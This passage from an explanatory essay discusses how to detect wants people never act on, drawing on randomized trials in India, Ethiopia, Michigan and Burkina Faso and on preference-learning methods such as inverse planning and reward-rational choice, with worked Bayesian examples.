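From 1993, an Indian law created a larger test by reserving the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. Villages with and without a woman in charge should therefore have been otherwise alike. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) compared them using 8,453 surveys of 11- to 15-year-olds and their parents in 495 villages.

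In villages that had never had a seat reserved for a woman, parents and adolescents had higher ambitions for boys than for girls. Where the seat had been reserved for two election cycles, this gap was 20% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents. The gap in schooling between boys and girls disappeared, and girls spent less time on household chores. Beaman and colleagues found no change in young women's job opportunities, so they attribute most of the effect to the example set by the women leaders.

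This is better evidence of what ordinary life can do than the films are, since nobody scripted the leaders or chose them for inspiring stories. But the leaders also held power, so they might have helped girls in other ways. O'Connell (2015) studied young women's education under the same law and ruled out several alternative explanations, including better school buildings and changes in the marriage market. The effects were concentrated among poorer households and among young women whose closest role models had little education. Ray's theory would predict this pattern, because a new example adds most to a window that contains few.

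Television may have a similar effect even when no one on screen resembles the viewer. A systematic review, *Policies and interventions to remove gender‐related barriers to girls' school participation*, describes a study by Jensen and Oster, who followed women in five Indian states from 2001 to 2003 as cable television reached their villages. Attitudes to women became more equal, and fewer girls dropped out of school, with no such change for boys. Jensen and Oster thought the likely reason was seeing life outside the village, but they wanted more research before drawing a firm conclusion.

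### Uncovered or created?

An advertiser could run the same kind of experiment. A good enough film about gold watches might make villagers want gold watches and work longer hours to buy them, but this wouldn't show that the film had uncovered a hidden need. A researcher who finds that people want a new life after she shows it to them has to explain why her film, unlike the advertiser's, uncovered such a need.

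The attempt rule, p × V > c, helps to separate the possibilities. A film that raises only p, the believed chance of success, leads people to try for something they already wanted, while one that raises V, the value they place on the outcome, makes them want it more. Effort goes up in both cases. In Ethiopia, expectations rose at least as much as aspirations, which suggests that p played a part. But expectations were measured by asking people what they thought they would have in ten years, and households already doing better had good reason to name a higher figure. Beliefs about what fertiliser would yield did not change.

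Even a rise in V can mean either that an old wish has returned or that a new one has formed. The seller who gave up on a shop may want one again. If the seller who never thought of borrowing now wants a loan, the film must have helped to create that wish.

**Researchers could check whether the new wish lasts.** Excitement about a film show, or a desire to please the visitors who put it on, should fade, so it is some evidence of a real wish that the Ethiopian households were still spending more on school after five years. But a wish that someone else created can also last, such as a smoker's wish for cigarettes. Behaviour can also outlast the wish behind it, because a family that has paid for six years of school has a reason to pay for the seventh. Motghare (2022) found that villages in the Indian state of Jharkhand went on electing more women as council heads after the quota no longer applied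 to them, though evidence from other states is less encouraging. Voters there may have come to want women leaders, or the women may have built up a following while in office. A wish that fades may still have been real. A seller who remembers that she wanted a shop, and then finds that no landlord will rent to her, may give up for the same reason as before.

**People who have lived with the result can say whether they would choose it again.** This is a fairer test than asking them as they leave the screening, because all four people in the Ethiopian films succeeded and viewers heard from nobody who had worked as hard and failed. Five years of farming would correct any false impression, but the study didn't ask people whether they were glad they had changed. The nearest measure is a ten-step ladder from the worst possible life to the best. The documentary group placed themselves about a fifth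 of a step higher than people who had seen nothing, but not reliably higher than the comedy group.

Even a clear endorsement would leave some doubt, because people's standards change with their circumstances. The seller with the umbrella also endorses her life, and a researcher who distrusts her contentment can't simply trust that of someone who has spent five years working towards a new goal. Regret is no easier to interpret. Dalton and colleagues cite a study of Chinese villagers who had moved to cities and were less happy than people who had stayed in either place, apparently because their aspirations had risen unexpectedly. The migrants might have been unhappy because they had never really wanted city life, or because they had got it and then wanted more.

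**Effort at a person's own expense is stronger evidence of a want than words.** The Ethiopian households received no money, so they paid for any school or vets out of very small budgets. They are therefore unlikely to have been only saying what the interviewers hoped to hear. Their spending shows that they have the want now, but not where it came from, since people work hard for gold watches too. It also can't show that the effort is good for them. The poorest seller in the table, for example, works only because her new aspiration would make it painful to stay where she is.

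It also matters whose effort it is. Parents in Doba paid for the uniforms and books, but their children spent the extra half hour a day in school. O'Connell writes of women leaders affecting educational preferences "of, or for, young women", and the two could be quite different. A father may start wanting his daughter to finish school whether or not she wants to.

**The most telling sign is that people changed behaviour that nobody had shown them.** Bernard and colleagues found no increase in any of the fifteen activities they checked from the documentaries, such as buying a pump. Spending on school rose, although the films hardly mentioned it. The households seem to have taken a general ambition from the films, rather than a wish for the things shown, and applied it to what already mattered to them, which was often what their better-off neighbours were doing. The Indian results follow the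 same pattern, since girls who saw a woman run a council stayed in school longer.

This counts against simple copying, but the fifteen activities were already common in the area, so they may have had little room to spread, and a pump may have been too expensive for most viewers. The films also had a message that people did follow. Teyiba recalls that she used to "work like a donkey", and the clearest change in the viewers' own behaviour was that they worked longer hours. A film can make people want to get ahead in general, just as it can make them want a watch, and they would then want whatever was available.

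The comparison with the comedy rules out the outing and the projector as causes of the results, but not persuasion, because the comedy was not made to persuade anyone. Researchers could show another group an equally moving documentary about people who are content with a small farm and more time for family and prayer, and show a third group both this film and the original documentary. If each group wants whatever life it saw, the films are creating wishes. If most people who see both choose the same life, and still prefer it after trying it, there is much stronger evidence that they were already inclined towards it.

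The seller who gave up on a shop may also have left older evidence of her wish. She might have told her sister about the plan ten years ago, or still have the sign she painted for it. If she wants the same thing after seeing the film, the old wish has probably returned. The seller who never thought of borrowing can't have left such evidence. If she wants a loan after seeing the film, a researcher can say that she wants one now and came to want it easily, but not that she wanted it before.

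## Watching what people do when a barrier is removed

A seller who tells an interviewer that she would apply for a loan if the bank were more generous may be wrong about herself or saying so out of politeness. The bank can find out by becoming more generous. In each of the invented towns B and C, it approves one application in twenty and only 60 sellers apply, and its files for the two towns have been identical for years. If the bank starts approving half of all applications and the sellers believe it, the attempt threshold drops from 20 to 2. Another 540 sellers then apply in town B, but nobody new applies in town C, because everyone there who wanted a loan was already applying.

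The change also shows roughly how much the newcomers want a loan. Before it, applying made sense only for people who valued a loan at more than 20. Afterwards, the threshold was 2. The newcomers applied only after the change, so they value a loan at between 2 and 20. (The true figure is 10.) A bank could narrow this range by raising its approval rate in several small steps.

Refusals in town B rise from 57 to 300 because people who had given up start trying, and some of them fail. So a rise in failures doesn't show that the reform has gone wrong.

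### Designing the test

The researcher has to name the barrier precisely enough to change it. "Poverty" is too broad for that, but a bank can drop its rule that applicants must bring a guarantor. She should then change only that one thing. If the bank drops the rule, cuts its interest rate and advertises on the radio in the same month, a rush of applications won't show what had been stopping people. The lower rate is a particular problem because it makes the loan better than the one the sellers had ignored.

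A bad harvest might also send people to the bank that month, so the researcher needs a comparison group that keeps the old rules. A lottery is the best way to choose it. Where people are likely to talk to each other, the lottery should select whole villages or schools.

She should count attempts as well as outcomes. If the bank has money for only three loans, the number of loans will stay the same however many people apply. She also has to check that people heard about the change and believed it, and keep watching after the first rush.

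When only one barrier is changed at a time, a second barrier can hide most of the effect. Suppose that sellers in town B must also bring a guarantor, and that asking someone adds a burden of 8 in embarrassment and favours owed. The total burden of applying is then 9 instead of 1. The table shows how many sellers apply under each combination of rules.

| | Bank approves one in twenty | Bank approves half |
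|---|---|---|
| Guarantor needed | 0 | 60 |
| No guarantor needed | 60 | 600 |

With both barriers in place, the threshold is 180 and nobody applies. If either one is removed, only the 60 keenest sellers apply, but if both are removed, all 600 do. A researcher who tested each change separately would miss nine tenths of the people who want a loan, so she also needs a group that gets both changes.

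### A promise of free tuition

Poor students often attend less selective colleges than their qualifications would allow. The University of Michigan is the most selective college in its state, and it is cheap for these students. For families with incomes under $30,000, it cost an average of $3,249 a year after grants, compared with $7,058 at Michigan State and $12,316 at Eastern Michigan. But students learned their own price only after they had applied, filled in financial aid forms and been admitted. *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more poor students would apply if they knew the price beforehand.

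The researchers needed a list that included students who had never thought of applying. Because Michigan's entrance exam is compulsory, the state's records covered students who might not have signed up for it otherwise. Over two years, the researchers picked 3,910 students from these records who had high marks and whose families were poor enough to qualify for subsidised school meals. They then used a lottery between schools to divide the students into two groups.

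In September of their last school year, 1,932 students received a large packet in the university's colours. In a letter, the university's president praised their work, urged them to apply and promised to cover four years of tuition and fees if they got in. They did not have to fill in aid forms to get the money, and coupons in the packet waived the application fee. Their parents got a letter and their school principals an email. The other 1,978 students got the university's usual brochures.

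The promise brought students very little extra money. About 90% of similar students in earlier years had received grants that covered at least their tuition, and students who enrolled from the two groups received almost the same aid. About 40% of those with the promise visited a personal web page advertised in the packet, so at least that many had probably read the packet.

| | With the promise | With brochures only |
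|---|---|---|
| Applied | 68% | 26% |
| Got in | 32% | 15% |
| Enrolled | 27% | 12% |
| Applied but did not get in | 36% | 11% |

Out of 100 students who received only the brochures, 15 got in, 11 applied but did not get in, 42 would have applied if they had received the promise, and 32 would not have applied even then. (This assumes that the promise put nobody off applying. If it did, more than 42 would have responded to it.) The university's record of failures includes the 11 but none of the 42. A learner that relied on it would find only about a fifth of the 53 students who did not get in but would have applied with the promise.

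The 42 might have applied only because they were told to in a flattering letter. Applying took little effort, so enrolment is better evidence that they wanted to go. The promise raised the number who got in by about 18 per 100 students and the number who enrolled by about 15, so roughly 86% of the additional students who got in went on to enrol. In the brochure group the figure was about 80%. Students who needed a promise before they would apply seem to have been at least as keen to go as students who applied without one. A few of the additional enrolments, though, may have come from students who would have applied anyway but enrolled partly because of the promise. The other 25 or so who applied because of the promise did not get in, and their applications are the only evidence we have that they wanted to go.

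Interviewers later held focus groups with 15 students who had received the promise and enrolled. Twelve had not intended to apply before the packet arrived, so a survey of their plans that summer would have recorded no interest.

The promise had the largest effect in places where few students had been applying. It raised applications by 48 percentage points in small towns and rural areas, compared with 29 points in cities. It also worked slightly better in schools with only one eligible student than in schools with several. The promise seems to have reached the isolated high achievers whom Hoxby and Avery described.

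With the promise, 36 in 100 students applied and did not get in, more than three times as many as without it. The admissions office worried throughout about "giving students false hopes". Removing a barrier to learn what people want is likely to disappoint some of them.

### Which part of the letter worked

The packet made the price certain, but it also told students that they could afford the university and were good enough for it, and it involved their parents. In *The Power of Certainty*, Burland, Dynarski and colleagues (2023) ran a second trial to separate the effect of the promise from the effects of the other changes.

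By then the university was advertising a programme called the Go Blue Guarantee, which offered free tuition to families in the state with incomes up to $65,000 and limited savings, but students found out whether they qualified only after they had applied, sent in the aid forms and been admitted. In 2019, a lottery divided 1,796 students at 477 schools into three groups. One group received the original promise. The second received a similar packet with the same praise, but one paragraph of the letter described the Go Blue Guarantee instead of making a promise. The third received the usual brochures.

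With brochures alone, 35% of students applied. Information about the Go Blue Guarantee raised this to about 44%, and the promise to 63%. Enrolment was 17% in the brochure group and 26% with the promise, but the information had no detectable effect on enrolment. The praise, the bright colours and the news that Michigan was affordable therefore account for about 8 of the 28 points that the promise added to applications, and the other 20 came from the promise itself.

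Burland and colleagues found that telling poor students that Michigan was free for families like theirs did not raise enrolment. Many more students enrolled when they received the promise, and a lottery had picked them from the same list. If the researchers had tested only the information, they might have concluded that these students preferred to go elsewhere, when the students actually faced a barrier that the information didn't remove.

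Aid forms probably didn't keep students away. In all three groups, 98–99% of those who enrolled filled in the main federal form, and students with the promise were if anything quicker to do it, even though they didn't need it to get free tuition. Extra money doesn't explain much either. In the 2019 trial, enrolled students with the promise got about $1,400 a year more in grants than other enrolled students. But in the first trial they got no more, and the effect on enrolment was larger.

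Burland and colleagues conclude that students value certainty. Of the students who enrolled without the promise in 2019, 88% received grants that covered their tuition, but none of them could count on it when they applied. Under the attempt rule, this uncertainty should not matter much. If a place is worth having only with free tuition, going from a 90% chance of it to certainty lowers the threshold by just a tenth. The effect in Michigan was large enough to suggest that students thought free tuition was much less likely than it was, or that they disliked the risk more than the rule allows. A learner that used the true odds would greatly underestimate how much these students wanted to go to Michigan.

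The trial does not show which part of the promise mattered most, because the letter combined certainty, a price of zero, and a commitment for all four years. Burland and colleagues wanted to test the parts separately, but only about 2,000 students a year met the conditions, and the university could not manage more groups.

### Six years later

Burland, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Mobility*, followed the students from the first trial for six years after high school. About 63% earned a bachelor's degree, whether or not they had received the promise. But the promise raised the share with a degree from a highly selective college to 26%, compared with 14% in the other group. The researchers had predicted that it would also raise the overall share of graduates by about seven points. It did not, because most of the students who changed their plans would have graduated anyway (77%,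 by the new estimate).

The follow-up also withdraws an earlier finding. In 2021, it seemed that about a quarter of the additional Michigan students would not otherwise have gone to college. Colleges have since corrected their records, which now show that 90% of each group went to college. Nearly all of these students were already pursuing a degree, and the want they never acted on was for a better college.

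Finishing a degree takes far more effort than sending a form, so it is hard to believe that these students were only going along with a nice letter. By the second year, only about one in fifteen of the additional students at the main campus in Ann Arbor had transferred to a college outside the university. But someone who has spent two years on a degree has good reason to finish it whether or not she is glad she came, and most of these students would have finished wherever they went. Their degrees show that they wanted a degree and found Michigan acceptable, but not how much they preferred it to the college they would otherwise have chosen.

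There is better evidence that some of them were interested before the letter came. When students sat the entrance exam, they could name up to four colleges to receive their scores. In the first year's group, 54% of those who enrolled because of the promise had named Ann Arbor, compared with 79% of those who would have enrolled anyway and 36% of those who would not have enrolled even with the promise. Naming a college takes a few seconds, so it is weak evidence about any one student, but it is a partial attempt that the promise cannot have caused. It suggests that about half of the students who enrolled because of the promise were already interested, and the promise let them act on that interest. For the other half, the letter may have revealed an existing want or created a new one.

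Burland and colleagues also disclose a second change in the first trial, which they learned about only after publishing their first two papers. The admissions office had offered 361 students in the promised group a deferred place at Ann Arbor, which they could take up after a year at one of the university's smaller campuses. These offers came after students had applied, so they cannot explain the rise in applications. But they added about six points to enrolment at the smaller campuses, on top of the 15 at Ann Arbor. Crediting the promise alone with the increase across all campuses would therefore overstate its effect. Researchers who depend on an institution to carry out a trial should ask its staff what else they did for the participants.

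### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

Family planning agencies have a standard measure of wants that people don't try to satisfy. A woman has an "unmet need" for contraception if she does not want to become pregnant soon, usually within the next two years, and is not using a modern method. By this measure, 20–40% of women in low-income countries have an unmet need.

The calculation combines a woman's wish about pregnancy with her behaviour, and nobody asks her whether she wants contraception. It counts a woman who would gladly have an implant if she could pay for it. It also counts one who is afraid of implants, one who is content with a traditional method, and one who would slightly prefer to wait but would not much mind a baby next year.

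In *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when such women no longer have to pay. They recruited 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso, each with a married woman aged 17 to 35. Almost 40% of the women had an unmet need. Price looked like a serious barrier, since 41% of the women said they could not afford contraception if they wanted it. The most common method, an implant, cost about $5 to insert, in a country where half of rural people live on $250 a year or less.

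A lottery split 100 health centres into two equal groups. Women near centres in one group received vouchers for free contraception, including follow-up visits and implant removal, and women near centres in the other received vouchers for a 10% discount. The vouchers lasted three years, from 2018 to 2021.

During that time, 62% of the women with the discount gave birth. The figure for women with free contraception was 1.7 points lower, which could easily be chance, and the results rule out a fall of more than about four points. Pregnancies did not clearly fall either, and the share of women using contraception did not rise. The government began making contraception free nationwide in 2020, but for most of the country this came too late to affect births in the study.

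About 17% of women used a free voucher for contraception and 14% used a discount one, a relative increase of a fifth. Dupas and colleagues also asked about contraception from any source, and found that the free vouchers had mostly paid for women who would have used it anyway. A researcher who counted only vouchers would have missed this and reported a success. Attempts need to be counted across all sources, not just the one where the price changed, because people may have switched from another source.

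The researchers suspected that price was not the only barrier, so they used further lotteries to combine the vouchers with other changes, which J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso* describes. Two hundred villages held public debates about family size and contraception, and in another hundred, people watched a film of villagers having the same debates. People then voted anonymously and heard the results, in case each privately disagreed with a custom they thought everyone else supported. Some households watched the film at home. Others saw figures on how far child deaths had fallen in their province, since parents who expect to lose children may have more of them. Births did not fall under any of these combinations, and the journal version, *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

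### Three readings of the result

Dupas and colleagues favour the simplest explanation, that families want many children. At the start of the study, 92% of the women wanted another child, and on average they wanted six in all. Unmet need can still be high in such a place, because it counts women who want a large family but don't want a baby yet. If they are right, the measure overestimated how many women wanted contraception.

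But another barrier may have remained. Before the trial, 39% of respondents said that their community stigmatised people who used family planning, and 30% of the women thought that modern methods were dangerous or caused sterility. The researchers tried to remove other barriers alongside providing free contraception, but the debates and the film did not change people's own beliefs or their beliefs about what others thought, and the mortality figures did not change beliefs about mortality. The trial therefore can't show what women would have done if those efforts had succeeded. However, free contraception had no clear effect on births even among women who had reported no stigma, or who did not think modern methods harmful, which is evidence against this explanation.

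The best evidence for a remaining barrier comes from a radio campaign in the same country. *The Media or the Message* (2023) describes how Development Media International broadcast the campaign on 8 of 16 stations, chosen at random, for two and a half years. Short spots ran ten times a day, alongside phone-in programmes, and addressed reasons earlier research had found for not using contraception. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Demand for Modern Contraception in Burkina Faso*, the campaign increased the use of contraception by 20%, and there is evidence that births fell by 10%. We would expect this if fear or misinformation had been holding women back, but also if the radio had persuaded them to want something they had not wanted before. The Ethiopian films raised the same difficulty.

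Births may be the wrong thing to measure, but that would explain only why they did not fall. A woman may want to decide when she has her children without wanting fewer of them, but if many women had wanted contraception for this reason, more of them would have used it and births would have come later, and neither happened. A woman may also want to stop paying for a method she already uses. In villages where interviewers could ask in person, women with free vouchers reported less violence from their husbands, possibly because couples had one less expense to argue about. Dupas and colleagues treat this finding with caution because they had no earlier figures to compare it with.

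Few women in these villages were probably going without contraception only because of its price. This seriously undermines reading a 40% unmet need as 40% of women wanting contraception and being unable to pay, though it doesn't show that none of them wanted it. The trial also weakens the case for trusting people's own explanations for not trying, since making contraception free had no clear effect even on the women who had said they couldn't afford it. Such explanations are worth testing before anyone bases a policy on them.

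### How long to watch

People sometimes respond to a change because it is new or because they expect it to end. If a bank waives its fee for one month, sellers who had planned to apply in the summer will apply now, and the rush will exaggerate how many people the fee had kept away. A researcher who kept counting would then see fewer applications than usual in the summer. Novelty is unlikely to explain the response in Michigan, because students responded almost identically in the first two years and strongly again in 2019.

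Ending the observation too early can also hide a want, because people may take years to regain hope. Suppose a seller judges her chances from the 20 loan applications she has heard about, one of which succeeded. The bank begins to approve half of all applications but does not announce it. Each year she hears of two more applications, one of them successful. After a year she knows of two successes in 22, or 9%, so her threshold for applying is 11. She values a loan at 10, so she does not apply. After two years she knows of three in 24, or 12.5%, so her threshold falls to 8 and she applies.

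If she had started with 100 applications and five successes, she would have needed seven years. A one-year study would find no response in either case. People who have seen more failure take longer to respond, so this method is slowest where deprivation has lasted longest. Some people, like most of the dogs in the helplessness experiment, may never find out that the barrier is gone.

An announcement can shorten the wait if people believe it. In Burkina Faso, deaths before the age of five fell from 179 per 1,000 births in 2000 to 91 in 2018, but people in the study still thought the figure was about 200 on average. The researchers showed some of them the true figures for their province in a simple picture, and over 95% said they understood. Three years later, their estimates were almost the same as everyone else's. Nearly 30% of the women had lost a child, and they may have trusted that experience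 more than a chart. Believing the Michigan letter took less faith in statistics, since it came from the university's president and committed the university to pay.

### When the law changes for everyone

When a legal ban ends, it is clear what the barrier was and when it was removed, but the ban usually ends for everybody at once, which leaves no comparison group. Saudi Arabia began to let women drive in June 2018. Until then women could not get a Saudi driving licence, so there was no useful record of refused applications. Some women had driven in protest, and the authorities had punished them. Using those protests to measure demand would have counted only the women willing to risk arrest.

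The number of women who got licences afterwards is a better guide, but it could be lower or higher than the number who had wanted to drive all along. A woman still needed lessons, the use of a car and, in many families, her relatives' approval, so some women who had longed to drive for years would not have got a licence. Others may have become interested only when they saw their friends driving. To separate these groups, a researcher would have needed to ask women about driving before the ban ended, and then see which of them started.

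A researcher can also remove one of the remaining barriers by lottery, for example by offering free driving lessons to some women and not others. Or she can compare the people affected by a change with people who aren't. Burland and colleagues did this with Michigan's application records. Among poorer students with high test scores, the share applying to the university rose from 13% to about 21% in the year the first promises went out. Among better-off students with similar scores, it stayed at about 26–27%, so a general rise in the university's popularity can't explain the change. Two years later, the university opened the Go Blue Guarantee to the whole state and advertised it on billboards and television. Applications from poorer students rose slightly, but their enrolment did not.

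## Combining the evidence in a preference learner

A bank's files, a survey and a trial offer each leave something out, but a preference learner can use all three if it has a rule for how much each should change its estimate. Computer scientists built parts of such a rule between 2010 and 2021, and work from 2025 and 2026 extends them. Only some of these methods allow for a want that a person has never acted on.

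### Allowing for what was possible

Li, Cushing and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, describe a poor graduate student who would rather travel by car but usually walks. A learner that only counted journeys would infer that the student likes walking. Their method corrects for this by recording which other options were feasible at each choice. Suppose a traveller takes the plane three times as often as the train when both are possible, and the train five times as often as a bicycle. The learner infers that the traveller would take the plane fifteen times as often as the bicycle, even with no record of a choice between the two.

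Li and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose favourite plans were the least often feasible. The learner gained a point when it agreed with a user about which of two plans was better and lost one when it disagreed, so guessing would average zero. On a parcel-delivery task, it averaged 0.34 without the correction and 0.85 with it.

The correction works for wants that people can seldom satisfy, but not for wants they have never tried to satisfy, because a plan the person has never chosen gets a weight close to zero. In the invented town B, the bank approves one loan application in twenty, so a loan is technically feasible for every seller, and the learner would infer that sellers who don't apply don't want one. If someone took loans off the list of feasible options, the learner would have nothing to compare them with and could correctly return "unknown". Li and colleagues also assume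 that "desire does not depend upon what is possible". They mention Aesop's fox as an exception but set it aside, so their method would misjudge the desires of anyone who has come to want less because less is possible.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because he hasn't noticed the cheaper, fuller packet in the same shop. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

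They simulated several kinds of error in small grid worlds and measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot then acted than it would have with the correct list of the person's options. Median regret was zero for every kind of error, but the averages differed greatly. The cases closest to an unattempted want are those where the best option was on the robot's list but never open to the person. In those cases, average regret was 0.23 if the list also contained everything the person could do. If the list left out some of the person's real options, average regret was 2.06 and the worst case was almost 25.

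As an example of how the larger error arises, suppose a seller in debt can either keep her cart or sell it. The learner has no data on the debt and models her as choosing between one cart, two carts and a shop. She keeps her cart, which is the largest business open to her but the smallest of the learner's three options, so the learner infers that she wants as small a business as possible.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which here would include selling the cart. The learner would then correctly infer that she had turned down something worse. But it would still treat the shop as an option she had turned down, so a longer list guards against the largest errors but doesn't solve the problem of unattempted wants.

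*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) addresses the peanut problem more directly. It tries to infer how a person's attention affects their plans, so that a learner doesn't have to assume they considered everything in front of them. But an observer has much less evidence about a seller who has never thought of borrowing than about the shopper, who at least walked through the shop and bought something.

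### Allowing for what people believed

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that jointly infers a person's preferences, beliefs and weakness for temptation from their walks around a small map of restaurants. In one example, the person eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The program still assigns a probability of 0.59 to their preferring the café, because giving in to temptation on the way would explain the visits to the doughnut shop.

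In another example, a noodle shop is closed, and the program's data don't show whether the person knows this. Their route suggests that they were heading there and like noodles, but only if they thought it was open. If they thought it was closed, they would have taken the same route however much they liked noodles.

The program treats an unattempted want as a learner should. It keeps separate estimates of what people value and what they believe, so it can allow for a seller who badly wants a loan but never applies. It can't determine how badly she wants it. If she thinks she has no chance, its estimate of how much she wants the loan stays at the value the programmer set.

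In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first infer what a person believes about the controls from how the person acts on tasks with known goals. They then use those beliefs to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown. They tried the first step with 12 people landing a simulated spacecraft, and the inferred beliefs explained people's actions better than the real physics did. The method needs several tasks with known goals, because a person's actions on only one would also fit the belief that any action leads to the goal.

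A researcher could adapt this to loans by watching how sellers handle a required application, such as one for a trading licence. A seller who puts it off until the last day may expect officials to treat her badly, and she may expect the same at the bank. Her delay would help to estimate how likely she thinks she is to get a loan, but it would not show whether she wants one, because Reddy and colleagues' method needs actions aimed at the unknown goal, and she has done nothing to get a loan.

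*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) extends the question of people's beliefs to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns from people's judgements of its behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that a person already knows how to get what they want. They study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well, and prove when the observer can be guaranteed to learn that person's preferences and when no guarantee is possible. Their setting resembles the months after a barrier falls, when a seller's first loan applications may be clumsy, but the resemblance holds only once she has started applying.

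### One formula for words and actions

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour as choices from a set of options, including demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. In their model, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to

exp(β × value of what the option leads to)

where β is larger for people who choose more reliably. The designer has to decide what the options were and what each one leads to.

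In one example, a robot finds a spotless carpet beside a paved path and infers that people have avoided walking on the carpet. That inference is reasonable if people could have walked on it, but a carpet in a locked room would stay clean whether or not people wanted to avoid it.

The formula can represent an unattempted want if the designer describes applying for a loan by what the seller expects to get from it. Suppose β is 2, an application costs 1, and the seller thinks she has a one in twenty chance of getting the loan. She doesn't apply 73% of the time if she values a loan at 10, and 88% of the time if she doesn't value it at all, so not applying is only weak evidence about whether she values a loan. If she thought her chance was one in two and valued the loan at 10, she would fail to apply only about once in 3,000 times.

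Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying the probability of each, which assumes that the signals are independent once we know what the person wants. Earlier projects combined two or three kinds of feedback, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, from 2025, studies a more diverse mix. Large systems can still depend on one kind of feedback. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what travellers want from a route, and improved route quality by 16–24%. A learner could not use those trips to find journeys that people wanted to make but decided against.

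Economists have a newer way to combine what people say with what they do. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses survey answers to sort people into types, rather than as forecasts, and then looks at how each type actually behaves. Someone who reports a 90% chance of taking a job at any wage is a different type from someone who reports 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one, even if both exaggerate.

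Suppose 60% of sellers say they would apply for a loan on generous terms. The bank offers those terms to a small group, and half of those who said yes apply, along with a tenth of those who said no. The estimate for all sellers is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%, while the survey alone would have given 60%. Counting applications alone would also have given too high a figure if the bank had picked mostly keen sellers. If 90% of the group had said yes, for example, 46% of the group would have applied.

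Méango and colleagues applied the method to an American survey. People under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor, and the survey later recorded what happened. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates from actual choices were smaller, and the combined estimates were close to them, which suggests that people's forecasts exaggerated the effect.

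The method requires some people of every type to have faced the situation. Nobody in town B has ever faced good odds of a loan, so a survey there can sort the sellers into types but cannot show how any type would behave if the odds were good. A learner can estimate how many sellers have an unattempted want only after the bank has improved the odds for some of them.

### Updating on one silent seller

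A learner can also reason about one person at a time. Suppose a town has 2,000 sellers, half of whom want a loan, and only people who want a loan apply. Before seeing any evidence, the learner puts the probability that a particular seller wants one at 0.5.

She has never applied. If 90% of the people who want a loan never try to get one, 900 of them have never applied, along with all 1,000 who don't want one. The probability that she wants a loan is therefore 900 out of 1,900, or 0.47. If only 10% never try, it is 100 out of 1,100, or 0.09. The same evidence lowers the estimate slightly from 0.5 for a learner that assumes the first rate, and much more for one that assumes the second. A learner that assigns equal probability to both rates would estimate 0.33.

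In the town where 90% never try, an interviewer asks the silent sellers whether they would want a loan if the bank lent to everyone. Of those who want one, 70% say yes, as do 20% of the others. That makes 630 truthful yeses and 200 mistaken or polite ones, so the probability that a silent seller wants a loan rises to 0.76 after a yes.

The bank then offers a low-commitment trial, such as a small loan for one month that needs no guarantor. Of the people who want a loan, 60% accept, compared with 10% of the others. Among those who said yes to the interviewer, 378 people who want a loan accept and 20 who don't want one accept, so accepting raises the probability that a person wants a loan to 0.95. Declining lowers it only to 0.58, because 40% of the people who want a loan turn the trial down. They may not trust the offer, or may want a larger loan.

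### When the answers share a cause

The figure of 0.95 assumes that, among people who don't want a loan, those who said yes to the interviewer are no more likely than the rest to accept the trial. Suppose instead that they said yes because they like to please, that half of them accept the trial for the same reason, and that nobody else who doesn't want a loan accepts the trial. Among people who don't want a loan, 20% still say yes and 10% still accept, but now 100 people do both, instead of 20.

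| Answer to the interviewer | Response to the trial | Probability if the answers are independent | Probability if politeness links them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Accepts | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Yes | Declines | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| No | Accepts | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| No | Declines | 0.13 | 0.12 |

After a yes, acceptance now raises the probability only from 0.76 to 0.79. In this town the most convincing person is someone who said no to the interviewer and then took the trial, since politeness can't explain that. (The certainty is a product of the invented numbers, and in a real town a few people would accept out of curiosity.)

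A learner that knew the four response rates but not how the answers were linked could only place the probability after two yeses between 0.73 and 1. Asking again does not help. If three interviewers each got a yes, a learner that treated the answers as independent would calculate a probability of 0.97, but if the same politeness produced all three yeses, the correct probability would still be 0.76.

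Researchers can weaken the link by having someone with no connection to the interviewer make the offer, or by letting people accept in private. They can also measure it by offering something that hardly anyone could want and seeing who accepts. Other shared causes are harder to remove. A seller who fears officials may hide her want from the interviewer and then refuse the trial, so her two negative responses provide little more evidence than one would.

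### Choosing the next question or offer

Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the next kind of evidence by how much a learner expects to learn from it. This can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. At a probability of 0.47, the learner is almost as unsure about the silent seller as about a coin toss. If the answers are independent, the survey question removes 0.19 bits on average and the trial offer removes 0.21. The trial is slightly more informative but costs far more, so it makes sense to ask the survey question first.

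Whether politeness links the answers affects who should be offered the trial. If the answers are independent, offering it to a seller who has already said yes gives about 0.15 bits of information. If politeness links them, it gives only 0.005 bits, so the bank would be paying for information it already has. In that case, the same offer to someone who said no would give 0.37 bits. A researcher who suspects politeness should therefore offer the trial to at least some people who said no.

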